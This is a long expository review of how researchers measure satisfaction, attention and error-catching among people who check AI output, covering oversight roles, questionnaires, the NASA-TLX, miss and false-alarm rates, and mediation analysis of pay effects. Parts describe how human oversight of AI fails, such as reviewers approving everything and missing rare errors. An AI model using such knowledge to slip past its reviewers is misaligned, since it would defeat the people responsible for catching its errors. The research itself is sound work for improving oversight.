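# Measuring human reviewers' satisfaction and output when they oversee AI systems

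## How reviewers' satisfaction, attention and output are measured

In human oversight of AI, a person is assigned to check what an AI system produces or does, and can correct, reject or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and organisations also use it where the law doesn't require it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate activity that people must be chosen and trained for. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

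Harm that did not happen is hard to count, so researchers mostly study the reviewers. They ask reviewers how they feel about the work, record how closely reviewers attend to it, and count how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. These measures often give conflicting results, which matters when deciding how to pay for oversight. If an employer pays reviewers more and they catch more errors, the raise may have worked by making them more satisfied with the job (an indirect path that psychologists call mediation) or in some other way. Nobody can tell which without measuring satisfaction and performance separately.

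### Who reviews, and when

Reviewers do different jobs. Annotators, often crowdworkers whom a platform pays by the task, check labels or figures that an AI system has suggested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people use tables from company reports to judge whether a greenhouse-gas figure, presented as the AI's, was right. Professionals check recommendations in their own field. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient, a senior radiologist may audit such decisions, and a safety officer may watch for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. Other staff read conversation logs. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who read students' anonymised chats with an AI learning assistant, at least five a week each, and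 wrote feedback on its answers. The user of an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, also becomes a reviewer whenever the agent stops for permission to act.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) identifies two groups of people suited to the role: domain experts, who can judge whether an output is correct, and people trained in how AI systems fail. Many actual reviewers have little expertise or training of either kind. For example, the crowdworkers in the emissions study got three screens of instructions and two practice examples.

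Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a reviewer a "gate" if the system needs that person's approval before an output takes effect, and a "switch" if the system proceeds by default and the person can only step in. A reviewer whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, even if approval is routine, while one who has a few seconds to veto an action is a switch. Researchers can score a gate's decision on every output. When a switch doesn't intervene, however, the record doesn't show whether the reviewer watched carefully and saw nothing wrong or was out of the room.

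When reviewers read logs or samples after the outputs have been released, their corrections can only change how the system behaves later, for instance through retraining. Baum and Laux count checking a batch before release as review beforehand, however long the batch has waited. Sampling also limits how many errors a reviewer can find. Someone who reads a random tenth of the logs and spots 70% of the errors in them has found about 7% of all the errors, but a score based only on those logs would be 70%.

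Requiring approval beforehand is not necessarily the stricter arrangement. Faas and colleagues argue that an approval step provides no oversight if the reviewer approves as a matter of routine.

### Satisfaction

Job satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how good their job is. A common short measure uses three statements from a questionnaire that University of Michigan researchers produced in the mid-1970s. One is "All in all, I am satisfied with my job"; another is worded negatively, "In general, I don't like my job." More than 100 published studies have used the scale, according to the *Michigan Organizational Assessment Questionnaire (MOAQ)* page on Paul Spector's website. QIC-WD's *Job Satisfaction* (2023), a research summary for the US child welfare field, recommends these three items for measuring overall satisfaction, and the 36-item Job Satisfaction Survey for employers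 who want to know which part of a job causes dissatisfaction.

That longer survey covers nine facets, including pay, so its total score is hard to interpret in any study of bonuses. A raise can increase the total by improving the answers about pay, even if reviewers feel no differently about checking AI output.

Enjoyment of a task is narrower than job satisfaction, since a person may like their colleagues and hours and still find it tedious to read transcripts. The *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), a questionnaire for laboratory experiments, has participants rate statements such as "This activity was fun to do" from 1 to 7. Intrinsic motivation is the willingness to do a task for its own interest rather than for pay or another reward. It differs from enjoyment, but the inventory measures both with the same items, such as "I would describe this activity as very interesting",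 and so gives them a single score. Experimenters can measure motivation separately by leaving participants alone and seeing whether they continue the task when nothing obliges them to, but an employee who reviews outputs during paid hours never has such a free period.

The same inventory includes the statement "I am satisfied with my performance at this task", which counts towards perceived competence. A study could therefore report higher "satisfaction" based on such an item without measuring whether people like the job.

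The last of these concepts comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). Faas and colleagues gave their tutors a 21-item scale measuring how well their lives meet those needs. A typical competence item is "Most days I feel a sense of accomplishment from what I do." The items concern life in general, so a bad week of exams could presumably change the score as easily as the oversight task could. The researchers also adapted a second questionnaire to the task itself, with items on whether it requires a variety of skills and whether it gives tutors information about their performance. These items describe the work, and a tutor could rate the task as varied and demanding but still dislike it.

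### Attention

Time per item is the easiest measure of attention to collect, because the software records it anyway, but it is a weak one. Beck and colleagues found practically no correlation between the time people spent on the whole task and their accuracy (r below 0.04). People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. When the researchers grouped people by total time and controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower annotators were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also changed more figures that were right. Time is therefore somewhat informative about a group of reviewers, but it is a poor measure of one person's attention to a single item, because a long pause may be careful reading, confusion or a phone call.

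Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give a second reason for caution. They had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who instead got tools for exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Inspection behaviour is a more specific measure. Software can log whether a reviewer opened the source document, scrolled to the end or ran the code. It can't log the comparison the reviewer makes mentally, and it can make an expert who knows the answer without looking it up look inattentive. Beck and colleagues mention a cruder check, watching for reviewers who accept or reject every suggestion. This will identify reviewers who have stopped reading altogether, but not those who read half the material.

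Eye tracking records where a reviewer looks. It can establish that the reviewer never looked at the relevant cell of a table, but it is weaker evidence that a reviewer who did look there checked the figure correctly. Some of the wrong figures in the emissions study appeared in the table, in the row or column for another year or category of emissions. A reviewer could look straight at such a number, recognise it, and accept it.

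Eye equipment can also measure strain, such as how well the eyes focus and converge. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review these measures along with self-rated fatigue scales and button-pressing tests of vigilance, and report that very little research connects any of them with detection or error rates. In one experiment they describe, forty readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day of clinical work. Afterwards they reported more fatigue and were less accurate (0.852 against 0.885, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The experimenters did not directly test whether fatigue and performance were related, for instance whether the more tired readers did worse.

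Predictions about attention from laboratory studies can fail in practice. Psychologists have long observed that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them over time. A trial in English breast screening, with data from over one million women, tested for this by having half of the pairs of readers go through each batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that their attention would not drop at the same point. Cancer detection was the same in both groups.

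A more direct test is whether the reviewer catches errors that the researcher already knows about, either because experts have established the right answers or because someone has planted the errors. This comes closest to measuring what oversight is for, but a catch can still be luck. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked for this by recording whether the reviewer named the broken requirement when rejecting an output, which happened in 98% of catches. Their reviewers were language models, but researchers could ask human reviewers to do the same. Another limitation is that the test measures only how well someone detects errors of that kind and at that frequency. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a well-established "prevalence effect", in which radiologists find a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rarer. A test with more errors than ordinary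 work will therefore tend to overstate how well a reviewer does in that work.

#### Self-rated load and the NASA-TLX

Researchers often measure cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, by asking reviewers how demanding the work was, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. Workload therefore depends on the person as well as the task, and two people can report very different loads for the same task.

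The procedure has two parts. The respondent rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The respondent also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times the respondent picks an item is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15:

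NASA-TLX score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

An invented reviewer rates mental demand 70, effort 60, frustration 50, time pressure 30, performance 25 and physical demand 5. The weights, in that order, are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the weighted score is 825 ÷ 15 = 55. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that produce the weights and simply average the ratings. This version is called the raw TLX, and it gives the same reviewer a score of 40. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) found a similar gap in a very small online study, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, where the seven people who completed the full procedure averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less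 sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick." Either version is usable, but a weighted score from one study should not be compared with a raw score from another.

NASA describes the TLX as the gold standard for measuring subjective workload, but HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires, gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. Hart and Staveland retested their participants after four weeks and found a respectable correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of ratings. The six ratings took under a minute. The performance item confuses people because it runs from good to poor, so a high number means the respondent thinks they did badly.

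The bigger difficulty for oversight is that workload ratings don't measure attention. Hart notes that ratings may or may not change with performance, and that a monitoring task that seems undemanding can be rated very high because it is boring. A reviewer with a high score may be working hard at the checking or struggling to stay awake. There is also no agreed point on the scale at which workload becomes too high.

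### Output

Five quantities measure what a reviewer gets done. An output counts as "wrong" if it was wrong before anyone reviewed it, and a reviewer "flags" an output by marking it as wrong.

- Throughput = outputs reviewed ÷ time spent
- Error base rate = wrong outputs ÷ all outputs
- Accuracy = (wrong outputs flagged + correct outputs accepted) ÷ all outputs
- Missed-error rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
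- False-alarm rate = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs

Beck and colleagues use the names undercorrection and overcorrection for the last two.

An invented example shows why the last two are needed. An AI system produces 200 outputs, 10 of them wrong. Reviewer A accepts them all, while Reviewer B catches 7 of the errors and wrongly flags 6 correct outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
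|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Correct outputs accepted, of 190 | 190 | 184 |
| Accuracy | 190 ÷ 200 = 95% | 191 ÷ 200 = 95.5% |
| Missed-error rate | 100% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3.2% |

Reviewer A, who did nothing, and reviewer B, who removed most of the errors, differ by only half a percentage point in accuracy. Measuring speed as well makes the comparison more misleading. If A spends 5 seconds on each output and B spends 45, A gets through 720 an hour and B gets through 80, so a manager judging them on accuracy and throughput would promote A. If A instead leaves each screen open for 45 seconds, the two look nearly identical on both measures.

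The reason lies in the error base rate. Write b for the base rate, m for the missed-error rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

Accuracy = 1 − (b × m) − ((1 − b) × f)

When b is 5%, a reviewer who misses every error loses only five points of accuracy. False alarms can occur on the other 95% of outputs, so even a low false-alarm rate cancels most of the accuracy B gains by catching errors. If B had flagged 8 correct outputs instead of 6, B's accuracy would have been 94.5%, below that of the reviewer who did nothing. The next table keeps B's two error rates fixed and changes only the share of outputs that are wrong.

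| Error base rate | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 83.4% |

When the base rate of errors is below about 4.3%, reviewer A, who approves everything, has higher accuracy than reviewer B. A bonus for accuracy would therefore reward approving everything once the AI system became good enough. The prevalence effect suggests that B would miss a larger share of errors as they became rare, so the table probably overstates B's accuracy at low base rates.

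Reporting the two error rates side by side solves most of this. Some researchers go a step further with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence the person needs before speaking up (the criterion, c). With H for the share of wrong outputs flagged, F for the false-alarm rate, and Z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, Benk and Miller give

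d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For reviewer B, H is 0.7 and F is 0.032, so d′ is about 2.4 and c is about 0.67. The positive criterion means that B flags an output only on fairly strong evidence. For reviewer A, both proportions are zero, so Z has no finite value and an analyst has to adjust the counts before computing d′ or c.

Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately is useful because they can change independently. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, where a "hit" meant finding a theme that was really there, people who saw an AI recommendation had about the same sensitivity as people working without AI, but a lower criterion, meaning they needed less evidence to say yes. This difference did not show in their accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw a larger shift among their language-model reviewers. As the account of how the AI had reached its answer grew more detailed, the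 share of correct answers that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the models as a group still caught over 99% of the errors.

All of these figures except throughput can be calculated only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. Beck and colleagues had answers that experts had settled in two rounds. In ordinary work nobody has such answers, so an employer can see what reviewers flagged but not which errors they missed. When errors are rare, the estimates are also imprecise. Reviewer B caught 7 out of 10 errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%, too wide to rank B against a colleague who caught 5. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe the same problem in radiology, where researchers must choose between very large studies and test sets with unrealistically many abnormalities. They favour the large studies because radiologists' behaviour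 on the artificial sets does not carry over well to the clinic.

### Self-reports and behaviour

According to the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, self-reported effort or interest often correlates at only around 0.4 with what people's behaviour indicates, so one questionnaire is not enough to measure everything. At that correlation, each measure accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other (0.4² = 0.16). Some of the gap is due to self-presentation, since it is easy to agree with "I put a lot of effort into this", particularly if the person asking also decides on the bonus. Behaviour can also mislead, since people whose self-esteem is at stake may persist at a task under pressure without enjoying it, and an observer would mistake their persistence for interest.

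Memory also limits what reviewers can report. Hart and Staveland point out that people are much more aware of the results of their thinking than of the process, and that each moment's experience displaces the last. Reviewers face a stricter limit because an error they missed looked to them like a correct output, so Reviewer A could honestly say there had been nothing to catch.

Behaviour cannot stand in for the questionnaire either. Reviewer B's 30% missed-error rate doesn't show whether they like the job. A study of whether pay affects performance through satisfaction therefore needs both kinds of record for the same people. It must measure satisfaction after the change in pay but before the performance it is meant to explain, and before anyone tells the reviewers how they scored. Otherwise a reviewer who has just learned that they won the bonus may report being satisfied because of the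 result, and the analyst will mistake an effect of performance for a cause of it.

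## Pay, satisfaction and performance in ordinary work

Research on ordinary jobs offers three accounts of how pay affects the quality of work. In the satisfaction account, higher pay makes people like their jobs more, and people who like their jobs do them better. In the incentive account, people try harder when they expect the effort to earn them something they want, whether or not they like the job. In the crowding-out account, people who are paid for a task they did out of interest come to see it as something they do for money, lose interest in it, and may do it worse if the money isn't enough to replace that interest. The economist Irsova notes that psychologists have made this argument since at least 1971.

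An employer of reviewers would make different decisions under the satisfaction and incentive accounts. If satisfaction improves performance, pleasanter working conditions might achieve as much as a bonus. Otherwise, a flat raise could make reviewers happier without changing their missed-error rate.

### Do satisfied workers perform better?

The idea that morale raises productivity dates from the human relations movement of the 1930s, and psychologists have tested it many times since. *The Job Satisfaction-Job Performance Relationship* (Judge, Thoresen and colleagues, 2001) combined 312 samples with about 54,000 workers. Researchers had typically asked employees how satisfied they were and compared the answers with a measure of how well they worked, which in more than 80% of the samples was a supervisor's rating.

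The average correlation was 0.18. Random error in questionnaires and ratings makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so Judge and colleagues corrected for it. The satisfaction measures had an average reliability of 0.74 (1 would mean no random error) and the performance measures only 0.52. Dividing 0.18 by the square roots of those figures, 0.86 and 0.72, gives about 0.29. Judge and colleagues corrected each sample separately and got 0.30.

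Satisfaction accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance if the correlation is 0.30, and about 3% if it is 0.18. The 0.30 figure estimates what the correlation would be if both were measured perfectly. A manager who uses a questionnaire to predict performance ratings can expect a correlation closer to 0.18.

The corrected correlation between satisfaction and performance was still 0.26 in the 34 samples with objective records of performance, so it can't be entirely due to supervisors giving better ratings to employees who are cheerful and pleasant to have around. Judge and colleagues estimated that true correlations varied widely, with the middle 80% running from 0.03 to 0.57. The average was 0.52 in highly complex jobs and 0.29 in jobs of low or medium complexity. The researchers suggest that people in complex jobs have more freedom over how they work, so their attitudes can affect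 what they do more.

The cause of the correlation is much less clear. Good work can lead to praise, promotion or money, which make people more satisfied. Judge and colleagues found five studies that tested both directions. Four suggested that performance affects satisfaction and two that satisfaction affects performance, although some of the five measured everything at one point in time. A third factor may also produce both. In one study, satisfaction and performance correlated at 0.27, but the relationship was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for employees' self-esteem at work. The same happened in other samples when researchers allowed for trust in management or uncertainty about what the job required.

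Winning a bonus can also make a good performer more satisfied. An earlier review, which Judge and colleagues describe, found an average correlation between satisfaction and performance of 0.27 in studies where rewards depended on performance and 0.17 where they didn't.

The other half of the satisfaction account, that pay makes people satisfied, has less support. Judge and colleagues cite research showing only a weak correlation between pay and job satisfaction. An earlier meta-analysis by Iaffaldano and Muchinsky also found that satisfaction with pay barely correlates with performance, at 0.06 compared with 0.29 for overall satisfaction.

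### Mood, weather and telephone sales

*Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (Bellet, De Neve and Ward, 2022) came closer to isolating a causal effect. The researchers studied sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months. Every Thursday, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt that week, and they answered by clicking one of five faces, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was the unhappiest face. Sales figures for the 1,157 workers in the final sample came from company records.

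A good week's sales can cheer a worker up, so comparing happy weeks with unhappy ones would not have shown whether mood affects sales. The researchers needed something that changed workers' mood without affecting sales in any other way, and they used the weather workers could see through the windows. Fog, rain and snow lowered workers' mood mainly where they were visible, and the share of outside wall covered by windows ranged from 3% in one call centre to 59% in another. Customers rang from all over the country, so rain outside the building had little to do with callers' moods.

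When workers' exposure to gloomy weather rose by one standard deviation, their happiness fell by about 0.195 points and their sales by about 2.6%. Dividing the fall in sales by the fall in happiness gives the effect of happiness itself, roughly 13% more sales per point. That is about 3.4 more sales a week on a base of 25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.0. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the visible weather affects sales only through mood. Bellet and colleagues looked for other routes, including temperature, sick leave and the number of incoming calls, and found nothing that changed the result.

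Comparing the same workers' happier and unhappier weeks, without using the weather, gives an increase of only 1.4% per point of happiness. Bellet and colleagues believe this simpler estimate is biased downwards. They may be right, but the two methods' estimates differ ninefold, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Most of the extra sales came from workers persuading a larger share of callers to buy. The effect was largest when workers were renegotiating contracts with existing customers and close to zero for routine orders. It was also stronger in weeks when customers were less satisfied. Bellet and colleagues conclude that good moods mainly improved workers' social and emotional skills. They found no sign that happier workers took shorter breaks or had better attendance. Workers who were one point happier answered about 5.3 calls per hour instead of 5, but this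 contributed little to sales.

A person checking an AI system's output usually has nobody to persuade, so mood can't affect their work in the main way it affected sales. Mood might still help with review by making people more attentive or more flexible in their thinking, but the sales data can't show whether it does. The study also measured weekly mood rather than job satisfaction, and Bellet and colleagues argue that theory gives better reasons to expect an effect from mood. They did not study changes in pay. The workers received a fixed hourly wage, plus a bonus if they met a target.

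### Incentives and interest in the task

Evidence that pay directly affects performance is mixed. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reports that two earlier meta-analyses found that people with financial incentives perform better. In a later meta-analysis of economics experiments, Irsova corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published more easily than dull ones, and found a weak average effect even in the laboratory.

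Cerasoli and colleagues examined how well intrinsic motivation, or people's interest in a task itself, predicts their performance when incentives are also present. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport or exercise, with 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the conditions. It predicted performance with or without incentives, but less strongly when the reward depended directly on performance, as a payment for each caught error would, than when the connection was indirect.

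Cerasoli and colleagues describe this as a kind of crowding out, but it doesn't mean that the rewards made anyone less interested. Suppose one reviewer is fascinated by the work and another is bored. Without a bonus, the fascinated reviewer checks carefully and the bored one skims. With a large bonus for each error caught, both check carefully. Interest now predicts performance less well because the bored reviewer has improved, though neither reviewer's interest has fallen. To demonstrate crowding out in the original sense, a researcher would have to show that interest itself fell after the reward was introduced.

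The same meta-analysis found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. For reviewers, quantity means throughput, and quality includes the rate of missed errors. If the pattern holds for them, an employer could use incentives to speed up reviewing more easily than to improve it. These findings are correlations. People often enjoy what they are good at, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that performance probably affects motivation too.

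Crowding out also requires that the worker be interested in the task to begin with. According to *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024), meta-analyses agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work but disagree about interesting work. A doctor who reviews AI diagnoses may have a lot of interest to lose, but someone who labels a hundred photographs of doorways probably doesn't, as Laux and colleagues assumed when designing their experiment.

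### A bonus for labelling images

Laux and colleagues recruited 307 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Each person judged whether the building entrances in the same 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. This was ordinary annotation, with no AI suggestion to accept or reject. Everyone received £4.50, and a randomly chosen half could earn another £3. They got the bonus if at least eight of ten of their answers, drawn at random after the task, were right.

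The researchers also varied the instructions. Some participants got detailed rules about steps, doorsteps and handrails, some got a shorter, incomplete version, and some got only the general standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
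| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |

The bonus raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points and time per image by 27%. When Laux and colleagues looked at each type of instruction separately, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only among people with detailed rules, who reached 86.7%. Extra care may not help much if people don't know what to look for. The rules themselves raised accuracy by almost 11 points, far more than the bonus did, but the comparison favours the rules because the researchers also used them to decide which answers were right. Participants with the rules had in effect seen the marking scheme.

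The bonus may have had a small effect partly because of its design. A person with the unpaid group's average accuracy, 78.2%, would have had about a 62% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right. At 80.1% accuracy, the chance would have been about 68%. The improvement therefore raised an average participant's expected bonus by about 17 pence, for roughly a minute's extra work.

After the task, participants reported how many images they had trouble with and how much the instructions had helped. The bonus had no detectable effect on either answer. The bonus group reported an estimated 0.23 fewer troublesome images, on an average of 16, but the margin of error runs from nearly four fewer to over three more, so a moderate effect remains possible.

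Neither question measures satisfaction. Laux and colleagues treat better ratings under the detailed rules as a gain in worker wellbeing, but the questions can't establish that. Their experiment is good evidence that a bonus can make annotators slower and slightly more accurate, but it provides no evidence on whether the bonus made them more satisfied or whether satisfaction would have mattered.

### How mediation analysis works

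A study that did measure satisfaction would still need to estimate how much of the bonus's effect on performance came through changes in satisfaction. The usual method is mediation analysis. In a hypothetical experiment, an employer offers a randomly chosen half of a group of reviewers a bonus for catching errors. Some weeks later, every reviewer rates their job overall from 1 to 7, and the employer then measures the share of errors each reviewer catches.

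| | Average satisfaction | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4.0 | 60% |
| Bonus | 4.5 | 66% |

The total effect of the bonus on performance is 66 − 60 = 6 percentage points. The analyst splits it up as follows.

1. Find the effect of the bonus on satisfaction, called a. Here a = 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 points.
2. Find how performance changes with satisfaction among people on the same pay, called b. Suppose that, within each group, reviewers who are one point more satisfied catch 4 percentage points more of the errors. Then b = 4.
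3. Multiply the two to get the indirect effect, the part that passes through satisfaction. This is a × b = 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.
4. Subtract the indirect effect from the total to get the direct effect, written c′, which covers every other route, such as greater effort. This is 6 − 2 = 4 points.

As equations, with i₁ and i₂ for the starting levels, the model is

Satisfaction = i₁ + a × bonus + other influences

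Errors caught = i₂ + c′ × bonus + b × satisfaction + other influences

Total effect = c′ + (a × b)

The analyst would report that a third of the bonus's effect came through satisfaction. It is important to hold pay fixed in the second step because people with the bonus are both more satisfied and better at catching errors. An analyst who ignored the bonus would attribute some of its direct effect to satisfaction.

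#### Why random pay is not enough

A correct calculation can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose satisfaction has no effect on how many errors reviewers catch, and half the reviewers in each group are highly skilled. The skilled reviewers enjoy the work more because they are good at it, and they also catch more errors.

| | Satisfaction, no bonus | Satisfaction, bonus | Errors caught, no bonus | Errors caught, bonus |
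|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 5.0 | 5.5 | 64% | 70% |
| Less skilled | 3.0 | 3.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.5 | 60% | 66% |

The averages are the same as before. Within each pay group, the skilled reviewers are 2 points more satisfied and the share of errors they catch is 8 percentage points higher, so the analyst again calculates b = 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and an indirect effect of 2 points. The true indirect effect is zero, because the bonus made everyone slightly happier and separately made everyone check harder.

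Because the bonus was assigned at random, skill was evenly spread between the groups, so the 6-point total effect and the half-point rise in satisfaction are both sound. But satisfaction was not randomised, and some of the things that influence it, such as skill, also affect how well people detect errors. If the analyst had tested skill beforehand and compared only people of equal skill, the false path through satisfaction would have disappeared.

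Mediation analysis relies on an assumption that the political scientist Kosuke Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. It requires the treatment to be as good as random, which an experiment can guarantee. It also requires the mediator to be as good as random among people with the same treatment and the same measured background, and an ordinary experiment can't guarantee that. Measuring skill, experience and self-esteem in advance makes this second requirement more believable, but researchers can't be sure they have measured every relevant trait.

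It also fails if the bonus changes something that affects both satisfaction and performance. For example, a bonus may lead people to read the source documents properly, which could make the work more absorbing and reveal more errors. Effort is then a common cause of both. Testing people before the experiment can't remove the problem, because the extra effort begins only when the bonus does.

Multiplying a by b also assumes that satisfaction affects performance equally with and without the bonus. That may be wrong, since Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation, which is related to satisfaction, predicted performance less well when rewards depended directly on performance. An analyst can allow for this by estimating b separately for each group and reporting two indirect effects. Differences between people are harder to handle. Suppose the bonus raises satisfaction by one point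 for half the reviewers, whose performance doesn't depend on satisfaction, and has no effect on the satisfaction of the rest, whose performance rises by 8 points with each point of satisfaction. The averages are again a = 0.5 and b = 4, and their product is 2, but no individual's performance improved through satisfaction.

#### Sensitivity analysis and better designs

The assumption can't be checked directly, but an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to find out how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. In Imai and colleagues' version, the analyst supposes that the "other influences" in the two equations are correlated, because of skill or some other unmeasured factor, and recalculates the indirect effect for different strengths of that correlation. In the simple model above, the indirect effect reaches zero when the supposed correlation equals the observed correlation between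 satisfaction and performance among people on the same pay.

If that observed correlation were 0.18, the average that Judge and colleagues found, common causes that alone produced a correlation of 0.18 would leave no indirect effect. Common causes could easily be that strong. In one of the studies Judge and colleagues reviewed, controlling for self-esteem at work made a correlation of 0.27 statistically insignificant.

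A better solution is to change satisfaction experimentally as well as pay. An employer could offer something likely to make reviewers like the job more to a random half of those with the bonus and a random half of those without it. If the offer raises satisfaction by 0.4 points and the share of errors caught by 1 percentage point, the estimate of b is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. Bellet and colleagues made the same calculation with the weather, and it needs the same condition here, that the offer affects performance only through satisfaction.

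That condition is hard to meet. Letting reviewers choose their shifts might make them happier, but it might also leave them better rested, and rested people may catch more errors however they feel about the job. John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha, also political scientists, have warned that an intervention aimed at one mediator often changes others, and that it may affect different people than the original treatment does. Satisfaction from choosing one's shifts may also have different consequences from satisfaction from being well paid.

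Sample size is another obstacle. If a raise increases satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations and, generously, the entire corrected correlation of 0.30 is causal, the indirect effect on performance is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and Laux and colleagues had about 150.

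Their paper also shows how a mediation analysis can go wrong. To test whether the extra time people spent explained the bonus's effect on accuracy, they compared how strongly time and accuracy were related with and without the bonus. They found no significant difference and concluded that time was not a mediator. But similar slopes mean only that b is about the same in both groups. Time could still explain part of the effect, because the bonus made people slower and slower people were more accurate. People with the bonus were also more accurate at any given speed, which suggests a direct effect in addition to any effect through time.

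### People whose work an AI judges

A growing number of studies measure workers' motivation or satisfaction in workplaces with AI, but in many of them the AI judges the people rather than the people reviewing the AI. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote messages asking for donations to a food bank. The researchers told some that other people would rate their messages and others that an AI would. They separately randomised whether the volunteers earned money for good ratings, at one cent per point up to a dollar, with $10 more for writing one of the 20 best messages.

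When humans rated the volunteers' writing, pay increased writing time by about 42 seconds, or 14%. Pay did not reduce the time they spent on an optional extra task, so Abel and colleagues found no sign that it crowded out motivation, even though the volunteers had offered to work for a good cause. Having an AI rate the writing instead reduced writing time among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with it, but made no detectable difference among those who cared more.

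Abel and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to explain the lost time. Volunteers thought the AI was worse at recognising an effective message. When the researchers held that opinion fixed, the reduction in writing time fell from 41 seconds to about 31, which suggests that doubts about the AI's ability accounted for about a quarter of it. Perceived fairness and transparency explained less. The researchers caution that they did not randomise these opinions, so the skill problem applies here too. For example, a person who dislikes writing might both distrust the AI and finish early.

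In an experiment reported in *Let Me Check on You: Job Quality Under AI and Human Oversight* (Nikolova, 2026), 2,172 Dutch adults read about a workplace where human supervisors, an AI system or a combination of the two monitored workers' safety. They expected job satisfaction to be 0.15 standard deviations lower with AI alone than with human supervisors, and 0.12 lower with the combination, although they thought all three equally effective at keeping people safe. The experiment recorded opinions about an imagined job and did not measure anyone's performance. "Oversight" in the paper's title means the supervision of workers.

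Neither result transfers easily to a person who supervises an AI, and the effect could even be the opposite. A writer who thinks the AI is a poor judge has less reason to polish a message, while a reviewer who thinks the AI does poor work has more reason to check it. The studies would apply directly to reviewers only if their employer also used AI to monitor or grade them.

### What the ordinary-work findings depend on

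In telephone sales, both the worker and the employer can see the results because the company records every sale. A typical worker at British Telecom made about 25 sales a week. Most of the satisfaction research uses supervisors' ratings, which depend on the supervisor being able to tell good work from bad. A supervisor who can't see which errors a reviewer missed may end up rating speed, politeness or the number of outputs flagged. Laux and colleagues could pay for accuracy only because they had already decided the right answer for every photograph.

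The incentive account also depends on effort reliably improving results, but a bonus can make people work longer with very little gain in quality. In the fundraising experiment, an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with an improvement of only 0.08 standard deviations in a message's rating. At that rate, the 42 seconds that pay added would raise the rating by about half a point on a 100-point scale, and the researchers detected no improvement in quality. Among Beck and colleagues' annotators, who were checking an AI's figures, there was practically no correlation between time spent and accuracy.

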